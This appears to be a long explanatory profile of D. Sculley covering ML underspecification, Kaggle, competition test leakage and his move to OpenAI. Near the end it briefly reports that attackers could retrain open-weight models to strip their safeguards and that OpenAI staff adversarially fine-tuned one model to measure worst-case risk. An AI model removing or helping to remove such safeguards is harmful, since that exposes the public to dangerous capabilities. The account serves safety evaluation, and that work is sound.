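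They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, then a standard image classifier. On normal ImageNet photos, accuracy averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated photos, it averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on normal photos gave little indication of its accuracy on pixelated ones. A larger model, pre-trained on far more images, was more accurate but had the same problem, with a standard deviation of 0.09 points on normal photos and 1.9 on photos with altered contrast.

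The medical tests used models designed for real clinics. Ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease differed only in the random start of their final training stage. Their accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set, and the difference was larger than chance would easily explain (p = 0.007). Two versions had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. The evidence from a skin-disease model is weaker. Of the four skin types the team tested, only one showed more variation than sampling noise would readily explain (p = 0.03), and one such result in four tests could easily be luck.

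For kidney injury, the team used records from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. It trained 15 models to predict the injury up to 48 hours ahead, using three network designs with five seeds each. All scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on a standard accuracy measure. The team then shifted the test records to a different time of day and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. The timing and choice of blood tests partly reflect hospital routine, since nurses take most patients' blood in the morning and test sicker patients at other hours too. The scores fell and spread out. Two models that differed only in seed changed many of their decisions, mostly for different patients or at different times. A model trained without the time of day did just as well on the original data, so its developers could have removed this weakness without losing accuracy.

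The language tests used BERT, an early large language model. The team trained it from scratch five times and adapted each copy to a task 20 times. On a task that involved identifying which person a pronoun refers to, all 100 versions scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. But the correlation between their answers and the share of women in each occupation varied from 0.26 to 0.51. The more accurate versions did not rely noticeably more on gender, so a good score did not require relying on stereotypes.

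These experiments are stronger evidence that the problem exists than that it is important. On pixelated photos, every ResNet-50 lost roughly 56 points of accuracy, while changing the seed shifted the result by only a few points, so picking the best seed would have recovered little of the loss. D'Amour and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that changing only the seed underestimates the problem because developers make many other arbitrary choices. That is plausible, but they mostly did not test it.

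### Stress tests and the IID assumption

D'Amour and colleagues used three kinds of stress test. A stratified test compares accuracy across groups, such as patients with different skin types. A shifted test uses data that differ from the training data in a chosen way, such as images from a new camera. A contrastive test changes one detail of an input, such as "a man is walking" to "a woman is walking", and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't.

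Passing one stress test is often a poor predictor of passing another. Among the 100 BERT versions trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, results on different stress tests were mostly weakly correlated. Developers therefore have to work out what their own application requires, preferably with experts in the field, instead of just borrowing a standard benchmark. Ensembles don't remove this need. D'Amour and colleagues warned that averaging many models, some of which generalize badly, may do worse than carefully choosing one good model.

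Sculley explained the underlying problem to Weights & Biases in 2022 as an argument between statisticians and machine learning researchers, which he called a caricature. The statisticians object that correlation isn't causation. The researchers reply that this doesn't matter under the IID assumption, because any correlation the model has learned will still hold in the test data, and the statisticians have to concede the point. Sculley said that researchers use the assumption because the alternatives are much harder, not because they think the world works that way. Once a model is in use, the correlations can break, and the statisticians' objection applies again. For example, a classifier that has learned to recognize huskies by the snow behind them will do well on a test set of snowy photos but fail on photos taken at a beach.

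Sculley also thought that larger models needed more testing. Developers collect billions of examples because they want a model to handle many different situations, and each situation is something else to check. A simpler problem, such as estimating how often a coin lands heads, needs only a few hundred examples. Stress tests will sometimes give conflicting results about whether a new version is better. For those cases Sculley recommended writing a detailed analysis of every proposed change and debating it before someone made the decision.

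Sculley wrote *Reliable Machine Learning* (2022) with Cathy Chen, Niall Richard Murphy, Kranti Parisa and Todd Underwood. The book applies site reliability engineering, Google's approach to keeping large online services running, to machine learning. The publisher, in a description on Google Research's author page, calls the way organizations implement machine learning "frankly, very poor".

Sculley also helped apply these ideas to protein research, co-writing *Using Deep Learning to Annotate the Protein Universe* (2022) with Maxwell Bileschi, Lucy Colwell and six others. They trained neural networks to predict a protein's function from its amino acid sequence. Because a random test set would contain close relatives of the training proteins, they also tested the networks on more distantly related ones. Their best neural model was an ensemble.

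### What newer work has found

ResNet-50 and BERT are now historical models, but researchers are asking similar questions about AI agents, which use language models to carry out tasks such as browsing the web or changing a booking. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. D'Amour's team had compared retrained models, whereas this study ran each task five times and compared runs of the same model.

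Their measure of consistent outcomes averages $(2p-1)^2$ over all tasks, where $p$ is the share of runs that succeed on a given task. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, but only 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five. The measure is deliberately separate from accuracy, so a high score doesn't mean that an agent performs well.

Accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability over the two years. Reliability improved moderately on simulated customer service and barely on GAIA, a set of more open-ended research tasks. Consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many agents handled simulated technical faults well but did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.

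Calibration, the subject of the 2019 study, improved noticeably in recent models. But an agent can estimate its average success rate correctly without being able to identify which tasks it failed, and on GAIA the ability to identify failures did not clearly improve. These results come from two benchmarks with one software setup each, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about agents in general.

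Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the customer service benchmark's 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26 for their main results. The agents looked much better calibrated on those 26 tasks than on the full 50. Some of their apparent overconfidence had come from correct answers that were marked wrong.

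## Leading Kaggle, and the move that followed

Kaggle runs competitions to build the best model for a problem, such as detecting credit card fraud or identifying whales in photos. The host organisation supplies a scoring rule and training examples with the correct answers. Teams predict the answers for a separate set of test examples, and Kaggle scores these predictions against answers the teams can't see.

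While a competition is running, a public leaderboard shows each team's score on one part of the test data. The final ranking depends on the other, private part. Without this split, teams could cheat by probing the leaderboard. If the score is plain accuracy, a team can change one prediction, submit again and see from the new score whether the change was right. With enough submissions it could work out the public answers without improving its model, but those answers wouldn't help it on the private part. Some competitions also have teams submit the model itself, which Kaggle runs on computers with no network access.

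### The 2022 succession

Around Kaggle's twelfth anniversary in 2022, its founders Anthony Goldbloom and Ben Hamner announced they were stepping down as chief executive and chief technology officer. Analytics India Magazine called the news a surprise but did not give a date or the founders' reasons. Sculley probably took over between May, when a podcast still introduced him as a Google Brain director, and August, when he spoke to Weights & Biases as chief executive. Everand's author page lists a second title for him, "GM of Third Party ML Ecosystems at Google", without explaining the job. The founders later started Sumble, a sales intelligence company, according to Capital Brief's *Kaggle co-founders close $59m raise for new startup Sumble*.

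(The magazine also dated Sculley's arrival at Google to 2008, with the first seven years spent on advertising. That fits the rest of the record, although the same article credits him with twenty years of work at Google, which a 2008 start rules out.)

Sculley had hosted competitions on Kaggle before he led it. In 2011 he launched a challenge there on semi-supervised learning, in which a model learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, to find out which of several approaches worked best on large datasets with very many features. Later he helped run Inclusive Images, a competition to build image classifiers that would still work on photos from parts of the world with little presence in the training data. This problem is an example of dataset shift, the subject of his research at Google Brain.

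In a statement about the new job, Sculley credited Kaggle's users with "unparalleled empirical rigour". Three years later, he made much the same claim for competitions and gave an argument for it.

### An ecosystem without a single score

Kaggle had almost 10 million users at the handover, by Goldbloom's count. Of these, 1.1 million had entered the beginners' competition to predict who survived the Titanic, and 880,000 students had taken part in competitions run for college courses. By August the total had passed 10 million, and Kaggle had a team of only 50. These totals don't show how many users were active.

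Kaggle also hosted about 160,000 public datasets and several hundred thousand public notebooks, documents that combine code with explanation. Sculley told Weights & Biases that more people came for the datasets than for the competitions, which he hadn't known before he joined.

Sculley compared Kaggle to a rainforest. Beginners bring enthusiasm and ask awkward questions, working engineers bring practical knowledge, and researchers bring new methods and harder problems, so losing any one group would hurt the others. Kaggle had no direct revenue model, but this didn't worry him much, because large companies also pay for research departments that don't earn money directly.

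The interviewer, Lukas Biewald, asked how to measure Kaggle's health. Sculley said he had typed nearly the same question into Google in his second week and learned that ecologists look at more than one species. Kaggle therefore tracked a grid of measures for its different groups, including new notebooks per day, participation in competitions, survey answers, bug reports and the number of papers that cited Kaggle, which was then almost 50,000. The goal was to do well across the whole grid rather than excel in one part of it. Sculley didn't describe the full grid or say how Kaggle would weigh a gain for one group against a loss for another.

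### What a leaderboard can and can't teach

Sculley's interest in competitions came from the same worry as *Winner's Curse?*, that researchers were inventing methods faster than they were testing them. He estimated that the top conferences published around 10,000 papers a year, each claiming an improvement of 0.5% or 1%, and doubted that the field had improved by 5,000% to 10,000%. He was joking about the sum, since the papers address different problems, but his complaint was serious. Doctors publish case studies, replications and meta-analyses, which combine the results of many trials. Machine learning researchers rarely published these because reviewers wanted new algorithms.

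A competition supplies some of the missing work. Thousands of teams work on one problem with the same data and scoring rule, and many explain afterwards what they tried, including good ideas that failed. Sculley called this "ablation studies at scale", referring to the component-by-component tests that *Winner's Curse?* had recommended. The comparison is a little generous, because a proper ablation changes one thing at a time, while two teams on a leaderboard may differ in their data cleaning, model and hours spent. A competition shows fairly reliably which entry did better, but finding out why requires reading the write-ups or running more experiments.

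Biewald also raised the standard criticism of Kaggle, that scoring high on a fixed dataset is the smallest problem in making machine learning work. Sculley had been saying something similar for years. He admitted that almost all of Kaggle's competitions ended in a single number while he was calling for rigorous, detailed analysis of models, and said "I notice the tension there." His answer was to change the competitions gradually. One that had just closed had scored efficiency as well as accuracy, and he wanted more that resembled production conditions.

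He also said in the same interview that Kaggle would host long-running benchmarks alongside its competitions, do more for working engineers and researchers, and continue its outreach to groups underrepresented in machine learning. He expected Kaggle's users to help check very large models, even though most of them would never have the computing power to train one.

By 2025 some of this had happened. Kaggle was hosting new benchmarks, and several of its competitions tested language models on fresh problems. The MIT Sloan Sports Analytics Conference's *Speaker Profile* of Meg Risdal, Kaggle's head of product, lists making AI benchmarking more widely available as part of her recent work. It also lists Game Arena, a joint project with Google DeepMind in which AI models play chess, poker and the party game Werewolf. Sculley hadn't mentioned game-playing in 2022, and the profile doesn't connect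 him with the project.

His view of benchmarks had also changed. In 2022 he wanted Kaggle to host long-running benchmarks, but three years later he argued that a fixed benchmark is compromised as soon as someone publishes it.

### Why generative models break the usual test

He made that argument in a position paper for ICML 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Position papers defend a view instead of reporting new experiments. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) starts from the IID assumption and credits it with much of the field's progress, because it let researchers share a fixed training set and a fixed test set and compare every new model on equal terms.

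The obvious danger was that researchers would reuse a test so often that they overfit to its quirks. Sculley and colleagues were surprised by how little overfitting had mattered. Recht and colleagues had collected new test images for ImageNet and found that models kept almost the same ranking on them. Roelofs and colleagues had found that public leaderboards on Kaggle were a good guide to the private ones, even with thousands of competitors trying to climb them.

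The old method worked well for the old models, but the position paper gives three reasons why it fails for generative models, which produce text, images or code.

The main reason is that people want a language model to solve problems it has never seen, which Sculley and colleagues call novelty-based generalization. A spam filter only has to handle more mail of the kind it has already seen. A test of novelty-based generalization should avoid questions that resemble the training data, whereas the IID assumption requires test and training examples to come from the same source. Many problems in mathematics, coding and planning are like riddles. They are hard to solve and easy to check, but an examiner learns nothing by giving them to someone who has already heard the answer.

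Generative models also break the assumption in a more technical way. Each reply in a conversation depends on the ones before it, so the outputs aren't independent. The space of possible texts is also so large that nobody can meaningfully check whether two collections of prompts come from the same distribution.

The argument depends mostly on the first of these reasons. Sculley and colleagues picture a small ring around every training example and require each test question to fall outside all the rings, but they don't say how to measure similarity or how large the rings should be. Suppose a model has seen a geometry problem, and the test contains the same problem with different numbers. Whether that counts as new depends on whether the examiner is testing arithmetic or insight. Even with an agreed definition, an outsider couldn't draw the rings, because developers' training sets are so large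 and often secret.

### When a test counts as leaked

If tests have to be new, leakage is the worst problem they can have. Leakage is any flaw that lets a model use information it should not have during an evaluation. Contamination is the form of leakage in which test questions end up in the training data. Sculley and colleagues report that every major language model they tried had learned the contents of Kaggle's standard test datasets in detail, though they give no figures.

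They propose a strict rule that people should treat a test as leaked from the moment anyone shares it online or sends it "over the wire" to a model. The second part is more demanding. Several well-known benchmarks, including FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, keep questions secret, but many of the models they test run on the developer's own computers, so the examiners have to send the questions there. Many developers offer settings that prevent them from storing prompts, but the examiners still have to trust that the policy won't change and that nobody who handles the questions makes a mistake.

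Other benchmarks use questions so recent that existing models can't have trained on them. LiveBench, for example, draws on new news articles and research papers. This approach also breaks the rule, because the source material is already online.

The rule conflicts with reproducibility, the principle that other researchers should be able to repeat a test and get the same result. They need the questions to do that, but publishing the questions spoils them for later tests. Sculley and colleagues would give up reproducibility first. They compare the conflict to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, and want researchers to replace fixed benchmarks with procedures they can repeat with new questions each time. A score would then describe how models compared on a certain date, with no guarantee that the comparison would hold later.

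The physics analogy overstates the case. After a competition ends, its organisers can publish the questions, and anyone can rerun them on a model whose weights were fixed before the questions came out, so it can't have learned from them. The conflict is real for new models, and for commercial ones that their developers can change or withdraw. The paper also describes a middle course. The FACTS Grounding leaderboard publishes half of its questions and keeps the other half private, so a model that does much better on the public half was probably trained on it.

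### How careful people leak the answers

The paper's case studies come from more than a decade of Kaggle competitions, and two of the best are from the same one. Breakthrough Listen, a project that searches for signs of extraterrestrial technology, asked competitors to find artificial signals in radio telescope data. Because no real alien signals are known, the organisers added synthetic ones to some of the recordings.

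They processed the files in order of their labels and didn't reset the timestamps. Competitors could therefore use the time each file was saved to tell which ones contained a signal, without looking at the data.

The second leak was much harder to see. The organisers had matched the average and spread of the synthetic signals to those of the background, but their code produced the synthetic signals as 16-bit numbers, while the background used 32-bit numbers. The 16-bit format rounds more coarsely. For example, it stores 0.1 as about 0.09998, while the 32-bit format stores it correctly to eight decimal places. Over a whole recording, these rounding differences shifted the average and spread very slightly, but enough to separate the two classes.

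Even shuffling data can leak information. In a contest to predict how fast AI programs would run, the organisers shuffled two of the five groups of data with the same random seed, and teams found that the order of one group helped them predict the other.

A model that exploited any of these flaws would have scored well but been useless on data from a real telescope or on a new program. The skin-cancer model that relies on a doctor's ink marks fails in the same way, except that here the test itself introduced the misleading cue.

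Sculley and colleagues conclude that competitions expose leaks because so many people are looking for an advantage. But the cases also show that competitions leak often, and the authors admit that each one "has more ways to go wrong than to go right." Competitors don't always share the leaks they find, and at least until the deadline they have a reason not to. In an earthquake prediction contest, a few teams discovered a research paper that described the test data and used it to their own advantage.

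### Tests that don't exist yet

The best protection is to score models on something that doesn't exist while the teams are building them. Kaggle's competitions have done this in several ways:

| Method | Example | What the teams couldn't have seen |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that nobody knows yet | CAFA 5, on the functions of proteins | Laboratory findings that scientists published months later |
| New questions | AI Mathematical Olympiad | Problems that mathematicians wrote for the contest |
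| Data from after the deadline | Konwinski Prize, on repairing software | Bug reports and requests from the next three months |

In CAFA 5, 1,625 teams predicted the unknown functions of proteins whose sequences were known, so no team could have looked up the answers. For the Konwinski Prize, the organisers froze the submitted models for three months, then tested them on real problems that programmers had reported in the meantime.

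Running thousands of teams' entries at the same time also means that a new question is equally new to all of them. If researchers instead test one model in January and another in June, the second may have had a chance to learn from the question.

These are good designs, and the argument for them doesn't depend on Kaggle, but they have a practical limit. Kaggle can run a model in isolation only if somebody hands it over, and companies generally don't hand over their most capable commercial models. The most secure kind of competition therefore leaves out many of the models that people most want to compare. For those, Sculley and colleagues instead propose a standard under which the major developers would promise not to collect test data or train on it, but this requires trusting the developers, which their leakage rule was meant to make unnecessary.

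### The objections, and who was answering them

Sculley and colleagues discuss several opposing views, including the view that benchmarking is going well enough because researchers publish new benchmarks almost every day. They reply that each benchmark is compromised once it is published, and that competitions differ because they have a deadline.

Another objection is that a good idea may arrive after the deadline. They answer that whenever they have combined a competition's submissions, the result has scored little or no better than the top entries, so the teams must have extracted nearly all the signal in the data. This doesn't follow. If combining the entries barely helps, they probably have similar strengths and weaknesses, but a new idea might still beat them all.

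On LMArena, members of the public write their own prompts and vote for the better of two models' answers, which provides a constant supply of new questions. Others think this already solves the problem. Sculley and colleagues consider it a strong step, but doubt that anonymous voters can supply the difficult, specialised questions that experts can.

The most radical objection is that independent tests no longer matter, and that each company should test models on its own work. Sculley and his co-authors accept this for very specialised uses, but say that elsewhere the field would lose shared knowledge of why models succeed or fail.

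They offer less evidence that competitions produce useful models. They cite a contest on how quickly mRNA vaccines degrade, in which competitors improved on the best existing predictions by 25% in four weeks. The hosts then confirmed that the solutions also worked on much longer RNA molecules. The result is impressive, but it's one example, and they list the link between competition results and real-world performance as a question for future study. They also define a competition as having an objective function that ranks the entries, so the tension Sculley had admitted in 2022 between a single ranking and a fuller evaluation remained.

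The paper discloses that all ten of Sculley's co-authors worked at Kaggle, which Google owns, and its acknowledgements thank Google for its support. Still, its authors were recommending that the field value their own product more highly, and the phrase "gold standard" would have been more persuasive coming from outsiders. No one outside Kaggle seems to have published a reply.

### The move to OpenAI

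The position paper also contains the first sign that Sculley had left Kaggle. The version dated 29 May 2025 lists his co-authors as Kaggle staff but marks him with the note "Work done at Kaggle", the usual wording for someone who has since changed jobs. He had probably left by the end of May, after about three years as chief executive. Neither Kaggle nor Sculley seems to have published a departure date or a reason.

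By August he had worked on a project at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), dated 5 August, lists D. Sculley among its contributors. The list is alphabetical and gives no roles, so it doesn't show what he did or when he joined.

The card describes two language models whose weights anyone can download and modify. OpenAI couldn't withdraw them after release, and attackers could retrain them to remove their safeguards. So its staff first retrained the larger model themselves, making it as dangerous as they could in biology, chemistry and hacking, and concluded that it still fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. They also added a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, because they wanted one the models hadn't seen in training. Sculley had long recommended similar practices, but the card doesn't connect him with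 either step.

No later technical work under Sculley's name appears to be public as of December 2026, and his title at OpenAI isn't public. He also doesn't appear to have signed any statement on AI alignment, catastrophic risk or regulation. His closest public remarks are his 2022 remarks about checking whether very large models work reliably in all the situations where they are used.
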